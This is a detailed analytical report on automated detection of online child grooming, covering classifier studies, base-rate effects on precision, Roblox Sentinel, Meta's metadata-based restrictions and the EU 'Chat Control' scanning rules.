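The segments in PAN 2012 are short and in no particular order, so nobody can use them to measure how early a system would raise an alarm. Vogt and colleagues combined its harmless segments with 497 complete chats from Perverted Justice. As new messages arrived, their system used BERT to judge the latest 50, and it raised an alarm when more than five of the last ten judgments were "grooming". The best version typically raised the alarm after 18 messages, in chats that averaged about 2,000 messages.

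That is impressive, but perhaps a little too good, because in the chats whose messages researchers had labelled by hand, the twentieth grooming message was typically around the ninetieth message overall. A system that reacts at message 18 may have detected a real early sign of grooming or recognized the style of a decoy chat.

The same version had a sensitivity of 96% and a precision of 82%, measured on segments because no public collection of complete harmless chats existed. The test data held 1,426 grooming segments and 11,733 harmless ones, so the system found about 1,369 of the grooming segments. At 82% precision, it raised about 1,670 flags, of which about 300 were wrong. This implies a false positive rate of about 2.6% (300 of 11,733).

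The table keeps those two error rates and changes only the base rate. The last two base rates are assumptions, and so is the idea that the error rates would stay the same on a live platform.

| Share of segments that are grooming | Source of the share | Precision | False alarms per correct flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | The test data | 82% | 0.2 |
| 2.58% | PAN 2012 | 50% | 1 |
| 0.1% | Assumed | 3.6% | 27 |
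| 0.01% | Assumed | 0.4% | 267 |

At a base rate of 0.01%, a million conversations would include 100 grooming chats. The system would find 96 of them and raise about 25,600 false alarms. If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each flag, checking them all would take about 4,300 hours, more than two years of full-time work.

For half the flags to be right at that base rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, roughly 270 times lower than the one measured. The test data could not confirm such an improvement, because a classifier that good would raise only about one false alarm among the 11,733 harmless segments, and could easily raise none or three by chance.

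The longer two friends chat, the more likely they are to be wrongly flagged. If their chat history is split into 20 segments, each with a 2.6% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%, assuming errors are independent. In practice, false alarms would probably cluster in the same few friendships, so fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but some of them repeatedly.

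Vogt and colleagues did not consider their models ready for use and knew of no published performance figures for the systems platforms were already running. The social app Yubo has reported an error ratio from live use.

### Later tests

Street and colleagues at Nottingham Trent University studied the narrower question of whether an adult is talking to a child. In *Enhanced Online Grooming Detection Employing Context Determination and Message-Level Analysis* (2024), a model labels each message as adult or child and ignores its least confident predictions. A statistical test then checks whether each speaker's messages lean clearly towards adult or child, and the system flags chats between one adult and one child. The team trained the model on Perverted Justice chats and tested it on other chats from that source and on PAN 2012.

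The best model labelled 88.8% of messages correctly on the kind of data it was trained on and 67.2% on PAN 2012. Faulty labels may explain some of that drop, since 68% of the PAN 2012 test messages were labelled as the predator's, a share the researchers thought implausible. Results were much better for whole conversations because many weak signals add up. The table shows these results at three levels of certainty required for the statistical test to classify a speaker as an adult or a child. The last column, calculated from the study's counts, again assumes that the error rates would carry over.

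| Certainty demanded | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision in the test | Precision at a base rate of 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1,106 | 66 | 26 | 97.7% | 3.6% |
| Middle | 1,073 | 99 | 15 | 98.6% | 5.9% |
| Highest | 1,025 | 147 | 10 | 99.0% | 8.3% |

At a realistic base rate, the strictest threshold more than doubles precision but misses 81 more of the 1,172 grooming chats. In the test, the threshold seems to have little effect on precision.

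Even these results are probably too favourable. Street and colleagues acknowledge that PAN 2012 contains about 80% of an earlier version of the Perverted Justice collection, so the model was probably trained on many of the grooming chats used to test it. Its examples of children's writing also came from adult volunteers posing as children. The flag indicates only that an adult and a child are talking, so on a real platform it would also apply to a grandmother and her grandson, or a coach and a player. Such chats would be rare among the IRC users and Omegle strangers in the data. The researchers intend the flag to be combined with other evidence, such as sexual language.

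Hamm and McKeever fine-tuned a more recent language model, Meta's one-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.2, on PAN 2012. After they removed non-English chats, 5,753 of the remaining 160,773 conversations involved a groomer. The model reached a precision and a sensitivity of 0.99, compared with 0.90 and 0.97 for an SVM. At a base rate of 0.01%, the SVM's precision would be about 2% and LLaMA's between 15% and 35%, depending on how the 0.99s were rounded. One in every three to seven of LLaMA's flags would then be correct, which would be a great improvement on the 2021 system.

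There are reasons to doubt that it would do so well. All 5,753 conversations come from only 394 groomers, about 15 each. If the conversations were split at random into training and test data, chats by the same man ended up in both, much as siblings did in Allegheny's first model. The paper's other main result is also puzzling. Hamm and McKeever report accuracy, precision and sensitivity of 0.99 for picking out groomers among 203,534 authors. A model with that precision and sensitivity on so few groomers would be more than 99.99% accurate. They may have rounded the accuracy down, or the scores may be averages over groomers and harmless authors, which would show little about how well the model finds groomers.

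Two studies tested how well language models judge the degree of risk in a chat, rather than whether they can sort chats into grooming and harmless. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) warns that models trained on sting operations may not generalize to real victims, whose chats differ from those of decoys and police officers. The follow-up, *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (2025), found that performance varied between these groups and that models rated some high-risk chats much too low, partly because of indirect wording. A sensitivity of 96% or 99% on decoy chats may therefore overstate how many real children a system would find. Hamm and McKeever cite an experiment in which people were better than machine learning at identifying 11 known communication strategies in the Perverted Justice chats.

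### Teenagers, dialects and other languages

The PAN 2012 dataset cannot be used to measure how often a classifier would wrongly flag two teenagers who are dating, because its sexual but harmless chats come from a site where strangers talk to each other. Vogt and colleagues warn that the lack of intimate conversations between people who know each other could lead to false positives. They list signs that might separate grooming from consensual talk, such as one person asking about the other's relationship with their parents, but teenagers who are close often ask each other about this too. Joking is just as hard to handle from text alone, because a boy who imitates a predator to make his friends laugh uses a predator's words.

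Street and colleagues hope that checking whether a conversation is between an adult and a child would separate grooming from consensual sexting. This might work for two 15-year-olds whose messages both look like a child's. It would help less with an 18-year-old and a 17-year-old, or with a teenager who writes like an adult.

Dialect raises a similar problem, because a model has little basis for judging expressions that are rare in its training chats. Researchers cannot measure this effect with PAN 2012, because the organisers removed usernames and email addresses and the collection does not record which communities the writers belonged to. Its language is also dated, as the chats are from 2012 or earlier and contain no emojis.

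The evidence is even thinner for languages other than English. Hamm and McKeever deleted text in other languages, as earlier researchers had. Roblox can detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English chats but lacks effective tools for Arabic, according to *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (Al Shouk, 2026). The company has turned chat off entirely in the United Arab Emirates, which prevents both missed cases and false alarms in its chat but also stops every child there from talking to friends in the game.

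### Roblox Sentinel

Roblox has run Sentinel since late 2024 and made it open source in August 2025. It is meant for kinds of text too rare to train an ordinary classifier on. It compares each message with two sets of examples, rather than drawing one boundary between grooming and everything else. The negative index holds about 13,000 examples from conversations in which moderators had found clear evidence of child endangerment. The positive index comes from users with a long record of good behaviour and no safety violations.

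The software turns each new message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures which index the embedding is closer to. It discards messages that resemble neither. Roblox gives "Where are you from?" as an example of a message that would match the negative index. One such question is not enough to trigger a flag, but the system may start to collect more evidence about the user.

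Sentinel then measures the skewness of a user's scores over time, which is how lopsided their distribution is. The calculation subtracts the average from each score, divides by the standard deviation, cubes the result and takes the mean. Suppose a user sends 100 messages, and 97 score 0 and three score 1. The average is only 0.03, which is easy to overlook, but the skewness is 5.5. A user with 30 scores of 1 among 1,000 messages has the same skewness, so people are not penalized just for chatting a lot.

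But skewness does not show why the three messages scored high. A lonely 12-year-old who asks three new players where they are from could produce the same pattern as a groomer. The negative index contains only the kinds of case that moderators have already caught. The positive index might underrepresent groups whose slang the chat filters tend to penalise, if their members more often have a violation on record. ROOST, an organisation that distributes open-source safety tools, has since released a second version of Sentinel that shows reviewers why it flagged a case and lets other platforms test the system on their own labelled data.

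On Roblox, trained analysts, many of them former FBI or CIA agents, investigate the cases that Sentinel flags, and their decisions feed back into its examples. Roblox has published the number of reports, but its account of Sentinel does not give the number of flags or the share that analysts confirmed, so outsiders cannot calculate its precision. If analysts reviewed 2,400 flags to produce the 1,200 reports in the first half of 2025, half the flags were right. If they reviewed 120,000, or about 660 a day, only 1% were. Even then, Sentinel would have wrongly flagged only about one in every thousand of the platform's daily users over those six months. A report is not proof either, since Roblox calls these "potential attempts" at exploitation.

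The company's other figure has risen quickly. Nearly 70% of the cases Roblox detected in the year to August 7, 2026 came through Sentinel's early detection, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*. This suggests that Sentinel finds cases before users report them. The figure does not measure precision, and it is little help in estimating sensitivity because the total excludes cases that nobody detected. In August 2026, US senators Hawley and Durbin (2026) asked Roblox how many accounts users had reported for alleged child sexual exploitation and what percentage of the allegations a human had investigated.

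Roblox has also tried to make grooming rarer. Its chat is unencrypted, so the company can scan it, and since January 2026 every user has had to pass a facial age check before chatting, as Roblox told the British regulator Ofcom. Children can then talk only to people of similar ages and to trusted friends. The age estimates for under-18s are off by 1.4 years on average. If the checks work, they lower the base rate, which lowers the classifier's precision, so a drop in precision could be a sign that children are safer.

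Some evidence suggests that Roblox still misses cases. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) identified unsafe messages that had got past the platform's moderation, and grooming was the largest category, although Sentinel may have flagged some of the senders later. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States, has also received more reports of sadistic exploitation on Roblox from the public than from the company. Roblox (2026) replied in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley that the center had shared only the number of reports, without the account details Roblox would need to investigate them.

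## Grooming detection from metadata

Text classifiers work only where a platform can read its users' messages. Metadata is what the platform knows about a message or an account other than what the messages say, such as who contacts whom, when and how often. Meta already uses such signals to restrict adults whose behaviour towards teenagers looks suspicious. However, the most detailed public test of metadata covers all kinds of unsafe conversation, not just grooming.

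### Signals that survive encryption

An adult who writes to a 14-year-old may be her uncle, so an age gap means little by itself. It means more when the adult contacts many minors who have no other connection to him, and when many of them ignore or refuse his requests. Meta's *Continuing to Make Instagram Safer for the Youngest Members of Our Community* (2021) gives sending a large number of requests as an example of adult behaviour that triggers a warning to teenagers. Other clues are how long an exchange lasts, how quickly each person answers, and whether one of them does most of the writing. Reports and blocks are probably the most informative, because a teenager who blocks an adult has usually read what he wrote.

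A service can collect all of this under end-to-end encryption, which lets only the sender and the recipient read a message. Interest in metadata grew when Meta planned to encrypt private messages on Messenger and Instagram, and researchers began to ask what a platform could still detect. Priti Patel, then the British home secretary, campaigned against the plan because she thought it would make children harder to protect. Some encrypted services hide more than the text, and *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* (2022) notes that metadata analysis may work less well if the server cannot see details such as the sender.

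Instagram has since removed end-to-end encryption from direct messages. In March, Wicho's *Instagram se baja los pantalones y eliminará el cifrado* (2026) reported that the feature would end on 8 May 2026, and that it had been off by default and unavailable in many places. By June it was gone, according to Agenciafe's *Instagram ya no tiene el cifrado de extremo a extremo* (2026). Metadata can now supplement text classifiers on Instagram instead of replacing them, but WhatsApp is still encrypted, so the company's servers have little besides metadata to analyse.

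### Instagram messages that young people donated

Ali, Razi and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Meta*, tested metadata on real private messages. They gave 172 Americans aged 13 to 21 a $50 gift card to upload their Instagram data and mark their own conversations as safe or unsafe. The data contained 28,725 conversations and about 4.2 million messages. Participants labelled 17,786 of the conversations and marked 2,389 of those (13.4%) as unsafe. The collection later grew to 195 accounts and more than seven million messages, according to *Unfiltered* (2025), a study of how teenagers discuss body image.

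These data avoid the main weakness of the decoy chats that most text classifiers learn from, because the teenagers were real and the recipients judged whether the messages were unsafe. But the 13.4% is probably too high for teenagers in general, because the study only accepted people who had had at least two conversations that made them feel unsafe or uncomfortable.

"Unsafe" also covers more than grooming. Harassment was the most common type, in 507 conversations, followed by sexual messages or solicitation in 383 and nudity or pornography in 319. Participants also marked gift-card scams. Sexual messages, the category closest to grooming, appeared in 16% of the unsafe conversations, and some of those conversations may have been between people of the same age. The researchers could not always determine the other person's age, so they could not use the age gap as a feature.

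Their metadata classifier used 11 features of each conversation, covering its length, the number of people in it, the messages and images each side sent and received, how quickly each side replied, and the participant's relationship with the others. The best version was a random forest. A second classifier used the text, and a third used software-generated photo captions and words extracted from screenshots. The researchers tested all three on equal numbers of safe and unsafe conversations. The last two columns of the table apply the resulting error rates to the mix of conversations participants labelled and to an assumed base rate of 1%.

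| Classifier | AUC | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Precision at 13.4% | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.81 | 87% | 22% | 38% | 3.8% |
| Text | 0.77 | 84% | 22% | 37% | 3.7% |
| Images | 0.65 | 57% | 17% | 34% | 3.3% |
| All three combined | 0.83 | 90% | 20% | 41% | 4.3% |

Ali and colleagues conclude that metadata was the best predictor of an unsafe conversation, but its lead over text was small and well within the variation between their ten test rounds. It is still striking that 11 simple features did about as well as the messages themselves. All the classifiers had high false positive rates. Across the 17,786 labelled conversations, the metadata classifier would have averaged about 12 correct warnings, 20 false warnings and two missed unsafe conversations per participant.

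The team also trained and tested the classifiers on the real mix of conversations, but the reported results contradict each other. The metadata classifier reportedly had an accuracy of 95% and an F1 score (a kind of average of precision and sensitivity) of 0.73 for safe conversations and 0.66 for unsafe ones. But 87% of the conversations were safe, so a classifier with 95% accuracy would have an F1 score of about 0.97 for them. If the 0.66 is correct, and precision and sensitivity were about equal, about a third of the flags were wrong and the classifier missed about a third of the unsafe conversations.

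### What the metadata classifier learned

Response time was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.53. The second most important, the relationship between the people, had a weight of 0.11. Unsafe conversations tended to be short and one-sided because the young person stopped answering. An earlier study from the same project, *Understanding the Digital Lives of Youth*, also found that unsafe conversations were significantly shorter.

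Metadata can help detect some approaches that a text classifier misses. In one exchange of 12 messages, a stranger kept asking a 19-year-old woman where she was staying and whether she had Snapchat. The text classifier missed it because the wording was not predatory, but the metadata classifier detected it because she barely replied and then stopped. The conversations that the metadata classifier detected averaged about 20 messages, and 76% were with strangers.

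It tended to miss longer conversations and those with people the participant knew. In one missed conversation, someone kept asking a 20-year-old woman for pictures of her feet, and she kept answering. This is a serious weakness for detecting grooming, because a child who has come to trust an adult keeps replying. The decoy chats that Vogt and colleagues collected averaged about 2,000 messages. A classifier that relies on teenagers going silent will mostly detect adults they have already rejected. That can still protect the next child such an adult writes to, if the platform flags the account as well as the conversation.

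A platform could do better or worse than the researchers. The participants stated how they knew each person, while a platform would have to infer this from who follows whom. But it would have the age of each account, its past suspensions and the number of people who have reported it, none of which the researchers could see.

Metadata was also worse than text for identifying the type of danger. When the classifiers had to sort unsafe conversations into five types, the text classifier recognized 89% of those with sexual messages and the metadata classifier 67%. Each round of this test used only 25 conversations of each type, so the percentages are rough. Ali and colleagues suggest using metadata as a first filter and reading only the conversations it flags. A platform would then read far fewer messages, but end-to-end encryption would still prevent it from reading the flagged ones.

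### Meta's "potentially suspicious" adults

In March 2021, Meta stopped adults from starting private chats with teenagers they weren't connected to, and in July it began limiting how "potentially suspicious" adults could find young people. The first measure applies to every adult, but the second depends on predicting which adults are suspicious. According to Meta's *Our Work To Fight Online Predators* (2023), the company uses more than 60 signals to do this, including whether a teenager has blocked or reported the adult and whether the adult repeatedly searches for certain terms. Search terms are not strictly metadata, but the company can see them without reading private messages. Engadget's *Meta is trying to prevent 'suspicious' adults from messaging teens* reported that when Meta announced further limits in 2022, it did not explain exactly how it would decide who was suspicious.

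A flagged adult keeps his account at first, but Meta restricts it. According to Meta's *Online child protection*, Meta no longer recommends young people's accounts to him, he can't comment on their posts or see their comments on other people's posts, and if he searches for a young person by username, he has no option to follow or add them. Meta has since stopped suspicious adults from following one another on Instagram. Meta's *Expanding Teen Account Protections and Child Safety Features* (2025) says the company now also tries to keep such adults from finding accounts that parents or talent managers run for young children.

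Meta automatically removes the account of anyone who shows enough of the signals. It removed more than 90,000 accounts this way between August and December 2023. In the same period, it disabled 2.6 million accounts for breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation.

These announcements give no false positive rate, no precision and no count of accounts restored on appeal. The number of removals shows how active the system is, but it would rise whether the system caught more offenders or made more mistakes. Newer figures have the same limitation. Meta (2026) announced on 4 December that it had worked with law enforcement to remove more than 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion (threatening to publish someone's intimate images). If 1% of those removals were mistakes, more than 18,000 accounts were wrongly removed, but Meta has not published the actual percentage.

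There is also no figure for missed cases. Some must have resulted from a fault Meta found in 2023, which had been closing users' reports unexpectedly, so that one of the system's best signals went unread.

Warnings may also produce some of the signals. According to Meta, teenagers blocked accounts a million times and reported another million in June 2025 after seeing a safety notice. Many of these teenagers may have escaped real danger. But if Meta shows a notice because it suspects an adult, then counts the resulting block as further evidence against that adult, a mistaken suspicion can seem confirmed, as a high score in Allegheny can.

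The age gap between two users is only as reliable as their recorded ages. If a 15-year-old registers as an adult, her messages to classmates look like an adult messaging children, and an adult who messages her appears to be messaging another adult. Correcting her age could prevent a false alarm about her and a missed case involving the adult. EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026) reports that Meta has been extending its AI age estimates since November to find such accounts worldwide. Wrong estimates would cause the same two errors.

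### Abuse images and grooming

In *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed online services that together have billions of users. The services agreed strongly that automated content scanning was the most useful way to find images of child sexual abuse, ahead of metadata and every other method that doesn't read content. But more services relied on users' reports than on any other way of detecting abuse. Pfefferkorn concluded that the effect of encryption on detection would vary with the type of abuse, and she encouraged companies to give more thought to methods that work without content.

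Providers' low opinion of metadata for finding abuse images is weak evidence against using it to detect grooming. Metadata is of little use for finding images because an illegal photo and a holiday photo can leave the same trace when someone sends them. WhatsApp bans more than 300,000 accounts a month for suspected sharing of CSAM, according to *Outside Looking In* (2022), but it does so partly by analysing unencrypted profile pictures and group information. Grooming, however, happens through contact with a child over time, and metadata is a record of contact.

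The case in favour is not much stronger. The NSPCC, a British children's charity, commissioned research on private messaging from PUBLIC, a consultancy. The NSPCC's *Tools to combat online harms* (2025) draws on a literature review and on interviews and workshops with 25 experts. It recommends that platforms intervene at every stage of grooming, share signals about users with one another and build a common collection of behavioural indicators for training detection models. It also favours tools that run on the child's device, such as software that blurs nude images. These tools examine content without the platform reading it. The recommendations are experts' judgments about what should help, and the published findings include no test of how often any signal is right.

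Such tests are rare. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on moderating encrypted services, found that 14% of the relevant works analysed metadata, and it called for studies of the approach's accuracy. That figure excludes works on devices that inspect network traffic. *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* explains that accuracy is hard to measure because a provider that sees only patterns in metadata rarely finds out whether the behaviour behind them was harmful. The paper therefore regards metadata as a coarse guide to where a service might aim more intrusive checks.

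The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) describes an industry that hopes to move from detecting and reporting abuse to a "predict and disrupt" approach like the one used against fraud. Banks can usually find out whether a payment they stopped was fraudulent because the customer tells them, but a platform that stops an adult from finding teenagers may never learn whether he meant harm.

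### Who looks suspicious by pattern alone

A youth football coach may message 30 teenagers at the start of a season, though few of them follow him. Some will ignore him, and one may block him after being dropped from the team. His metadata now shows an age gap, many unconnected contacts, unanswered requests and a block, all because he coaches the team. Teachers, youth workers or an aunt with a dozen nieces and nephews abroad can produce much the same pattern.

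Requiring more signals before flagging anyone does not solve this. Suppose a platform has 1,000,000 adult users, of whom 100 are groomers and 10,000 work with teenagers. It checks 60 signals, each of which appears in 2% of ordinary adults, 10% of adults who work with teenagers and 20% of groomers. These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes the signals are independent within each group.

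| Signals needed for a flag | Groomers flagged | Adults working with teenagers flagged | Other adults flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 7,290 | 6,954 | 0.7% |
| 8 | 93 | 2,484 | 26 | 3.6% |

At the higher threshold, the system flags almost no ordinary adults, but 99% of the remaining false alarms fall on people who work with teenagers. A company that checked its system on a random sample of users would hardly notice this, because these people make up 1% of users. It would have to test coaches and teachers separately, or let them register as such.

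Older teenagers face a similar risk when they turn 18. Their relationship with a 17-year-old becomes one between an adult and a minor, and if the 17-year-old blocks them after a breakup, that would count as a teenager blocking an adult.

LGBTQ teenagers may have more reason than others to look for support from people they have never met, some of them older. A 19-year-old volunteer who answers their messages would have many unconnected minors among his contacts. Hostile users may also report gay or transgender adults out of prejudice. These disparities are plausible, but neither the donated-message studies nor Meta's announcements measure them. *Examining the Unique Online Risk Experiences and Mental Health Outcomes* (2024) analysed 808 conversations that LGBTQ participants had flagged, but it measured the risks they met, not how often a classifier would wrongly flag their harmless conversations.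 Of the 216,332 messages in those conversations, 1,468 (fewer than 1%) were marked as unsafe, so a crude intervention could cut off many messages that were not.

The donated data could settle part of this question. In *Getting Meta*, 28% of participants were bisexual, 11% were gay and 19% were Black, so researchers could calculate a false positive rate for each group, though the rates for smaller groups would be uncertain. Ali and colleagues report error rates only for the whole sample. They also overstate how well metadata protects privacy when they argue that it reveals no sensitive information. A record showing that a 15-year-old writes to a gay support group every night is sensitive even if nobody can read the messages.

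### Why a contact limit can tolerate more false alarms

In the invented example with eight signals, the platform wrongly flags about 27 adults for each groomer it finds, so flagging is worthwhile only if missing a groomer is at least 27 times as bad as wrongly flagging an adult. That condition is easy to meet if the flag only stops Instagram from suggesting teenagers' accounts to the adult. A wrongly flagged coach may have trouble finding a player's profile, but he can ask her to add him some other way. If the flag sends his name to the police, he may face questioning and lose his job, and 27 such cases for each groomer found would be hard to defend.

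The benefits differ too. A contact limit makes it harder for a groomer to reach new children, but a police report may stop him altogether. That is a reason to start with a minor restriction when the signal is weak, and to report only after a person has examined evidence of an actual offence. Ali and colleagues similarly accept false positives from their classifier because the result would be an alert to the young person, though they recognize that users will ignore the warnings if too many are wrong.

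Mild consequences also make errors harder to discover. Meta describes its restrictions on suspicious adults as "not visible to the user", so a wrongly flagged teacher may never know there is anything to appeal. Meta also shares information about accounts that break its child safety rules with other companies through Lantern, a programme for sharing signals between platforms, and the NSPCC's research recommends more such sharing. A signal that justified only a hidden restriction on one platform could contribute to a ban on another.

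Some limits on messaging need no prediction. In written answers to the US Senate, Zuckerberg (2024), Meta's chief executive, described a planned default under which teenagers under 16 could not receive messages from anyone they didn't follow or weren't connected to. The default would apply to coaches and groomers alike, so no one would be flagged as a suspect. It would also block messages from harmless strangers, including other teenagers, but not from an adult the child already follows.

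## Scanning private messages in the European Union

European Union law treats private messages as confidential, so a company that wants to search them for signs of child abuse needs an exemption. The EU first granted one in 2021, and its institutions have argued since 2022 over a permanent law to replace it. Opponents call both laws "Chat Control". The institutions disagree about two choices that affect how often a flag is correct: whether companies may search everyone's messages or only those of suspects, and whether they may look for grooming and new abuse images as well as images already confirmed as abusive.

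### The temporary exemption

The exemption, Regulation (EU) 2021/1232, suspended some of the privacy rules for email and messaging services. It allowed companies to scan for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), new CSAM and grooming, but did not oblige them to. Most companies find known CSAM by hash matching, which reduces a file to a numerical fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of confirmed material. There are no such fingerprints for new images or grooming, so a classifier has to judge them.

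The exemption was extended once and expired in April 2026. About a week earlier, the European Parliament had rejected the automated assessment of unknown material by a single vote, according to a post by the campaigner and former MEP Patrick Breyer, quoted in a later update to *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate* (Tsai, 2025). In the summer, the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, used a procedural manoeuvre to get a revival of the exemption through (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*). The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote, adopted the revived exemption on 23 July, according to *UE prolonga até 2028 regras para deteção de abuso sexual infantil online* (Executive Digest, 2026).

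The new law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, runs until 3 April 2028 and excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. It allows Microsoft to search Outlook, Google to search Gmail and Meta to search Instagram, according to Kurier's *EU einig bei „Chatkontrolle“* (2026).

### Who may be searched, and for what

The European Commission proposed the permanent law in May 2022. Its draft would have covered even end-to-end encrypted services, by having software check content on the user's device before encryption (client-side scanning). Parliament rejected this, and after years of negotiation so did the member states' governments. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) reported from leaked papers that by June 2026 the main dispute was whether services may voluntarily scan all their users or must scan those under suspicion.

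Parliament's negotiators want searches limited to specific users, with a judge's approval, and to known material, which would leave out grooming. The governments disagree among themselves. According to a German diplomatic cable of 18 November, summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), at least nine want companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Several others would allow searches only for images, known and new, and some only for known images. France and Hungary called grooming a red line, apparently meaning that they will not accept a deal that excludes it.

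The sixth round of talks between Parliament, the Council and the Commission ended without a deal on 29 September, according to *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update* (Breyer, 2026). Ireland, which chairs the Council until the end of the year, said afterwards that it had no mandate to accept Parliament's targeted orders for private messages. It also insisted that new rules must not hinder or delay voluntary scanning for known images, new images or grooming in unencrypted messages, according to *Chat Control 2* by Alexandersson (2026), a Swedish campaigner against the law. Some governments might accept limits such as search plans, checks after the event and a focus on parts of a service.

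The governments' ambassadors met on 2 December to discuss a mandate for the next talks, due on 8 December. Reuter (2026), writing that afternoon in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reported no outcome and thought the talks were far from certain to succeed. Papers leaked the day before show that Ireland had proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning, which the negotiators had provisionally excluded. Another idea under discussion would combine voluntary scanning of everyone with broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the German campaign group Digitale Gesellschaft called this ridiculous, arguing that adding measures to mass surveillance is not a compromise.

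On grooming, the two sides go into the 8 December talks with little room to compromise. If the talks fail, the temporary exemption still applies until April 2028, so the governments would lose little at first by refusing Parliament's terms. Alexandersson (2026) reports in *Chat Control*, citing an unnamed source in Brussels, that the Council has discussed abandoning the permanent law if it can make the present voluntary arrangement permanent instead. The same source says Lithuania, which takes over the chair in January, does not intend to put any effort into the issue.

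### What the published error ratios count

Companies that scan under the exemption must publish error figures. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) collects the 2023 and 2024 figures from Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo, a social app for meeting new people.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | What the ratio measures |
|---|---|---|---|
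| Yubo | 20% | 13% | Share of automatic grooming flags on which moderators took no action |
| Google | 1.14% | 0.54% | Share of hash matches that human reviewers did not confirm |
| Meta | 0.32% | 0.12% | Share of the items Meta acted on that it later restored |
| LinkedIn | 0% | 0% | Share of appeals that succeeded (0 of 0) |
| Microsoft | none | none | Microsoft said it had too little data |

None of these figures, which the Commission lists as false positives, is a false positive rate. Google's and Yubo's ratios are the share of flags that were wrong, which is 100% minus precision. They also concern different tasks, since Google's covers only hash matching and Yubo's covers mainly the much harder job of recognising grooming. Google also uses classifiers to look for new images, but published no error ratio for the classifiers.

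Meta's ratio counts a mistake only if a user appealed and won. In 2023 Meta acted on 3.6 million items in its EU users' messages. Users appealed about 254,500 of these decisions, or 7%, and Meta restored about 11,600 items. The restored items were 0.32% of all those it acted on but 4.6% of those appealed. If the unappealed decisions were wrong just as often as the appealed ones, Meta would have made about 164,000 mistakes. The true number is probably between 11,600 and 164,000, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. In 2024 Meta restored 0.12% of the items it acted on and 2.3% of those appealed.

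A fall in successful appeals also does not prove that a system has improved. At Yubo, complaints fell by 97% between 2023 and 2024, from 1,159 to 31, while the cases it identified fell by only 42%, from 7,720 to 4,484. This suggests that the number of complaints depends on something other than the number of mistakes, perhaps on how a company counts complaints or how easy it is to make one.

Hash matching produces few false alarms. The Commission cites an estimate for PhotoDNA, the most widely used tool, of at most one false match in 50 billion. At that rate, the 9.6 billion items Microsoft processed worldwide in 2024 would produce a false match about once in five years. But Google's reviewers rejected 18 of 1,576 matches in 2023. At one in 50 billion, Google would have had to scan 900 billion items to get 18 false matches by chance. More likely, some files on the lists did not belong there,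 or reviewers disagreed with the people who had listed them. The estimate for PhotoDNA does not cover mistakes of this kind.

### How a precision of 99% can become 0.24%

For new images, the Commission relies on a figure from Thorn, an American non-profit that makes detection software. Thorn's classifier can reach a precision of 99%. The Commission's report equates this with a false positive rate of 0.1%, but the two figures correspond only at a particular base rate.

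If the classifier finds 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of other images, a flag multiplies the odds that an image is abusive by 0.9/0.001, or 900. For a precision of 99%, the odds after a flag must be 99 to 1, so the odds before it must be 99/900, or 0.11 to 1, which means about one image in ten must be abusive. The assumed 90% makes little difference, since at 50% the share would have to be about one in six.

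The share of abusive items is much smaller in private messages. Microsoft identified more than 26,000 of its 9.6 billion items as CSAM, or 0.00027%. This is a lower bound on prevalence, because hash matching cannot find new images. In the table, only the share of abusive items changes, while sensitivity stays at 90% and the false positive rate at 0.1%.

| Share of items that are abusive | Source of the share | Precision | False alarms per correct flag |
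|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Needed for the Commission's two figures to agree | 99% | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | Assumed | 47% | 1 |
| 0.027% | A hundred times Microsoft's share | 20% | 4 |
| 0.00027% | Microsoft, worldwide | 0.24% | 412 |

If the share of abusive items were the same as Microsoft's, a billion items would include 2,700 abusive ones. The classifier would find 2,430 of them and wrongly flag about a million other items. On LinkedIn, which found one abusive image among more than 24 million images and videos from the EU in 2024, an even smaller share of flagged items would be abusive.

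The Commission points out that companies can choose their threshold and have people review the flags, and both help. But reaching 99% precision at Microsoft's share of abusive images, without losing sensitivity, would require a false positive rate of about one in 41 million. Raising the threshold would lower the rate only part of the way and would miss more abusive images. If the threshold stayed the same, reviewers would have to look at about 9.6 million harmless private files for a year of Microsoft's traffic. At ten seconds each, that is about 27,000 hours of work, and some of the files would be family photos or intimate pictures of adults.

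The example also bears on the dispute over whom to search. Among the accounts of people whom a judge has good reason to suspect, one item in ten could conceivably be abusive, and the classifier's flags would then almost always be right. Parliament would limit searches to such suspects, for whom a classifier works best, but would allow searches only for known images, which need no classifier. Most governments would allow classifiers to search for new images across all users, where their flags are least reliable. However, Parliament's approach cannot find an offender whom nobody suspects.

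### Grooming flags and grooming reports

Yubo's error ratio is the only one in the report that comes from grooming detection on a live service. In the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2023), which covers 2021 and 2022, none of the five companies involved reported data on detecting grooming in text.

The Commission reports an "accuracy rate" of 87% for Yubo in 2024. This figure is precision, because it is the share of flags that moderators confirmed. The Commission presents it alongside the often quoted 92% accuracy from research, which is a different measure.

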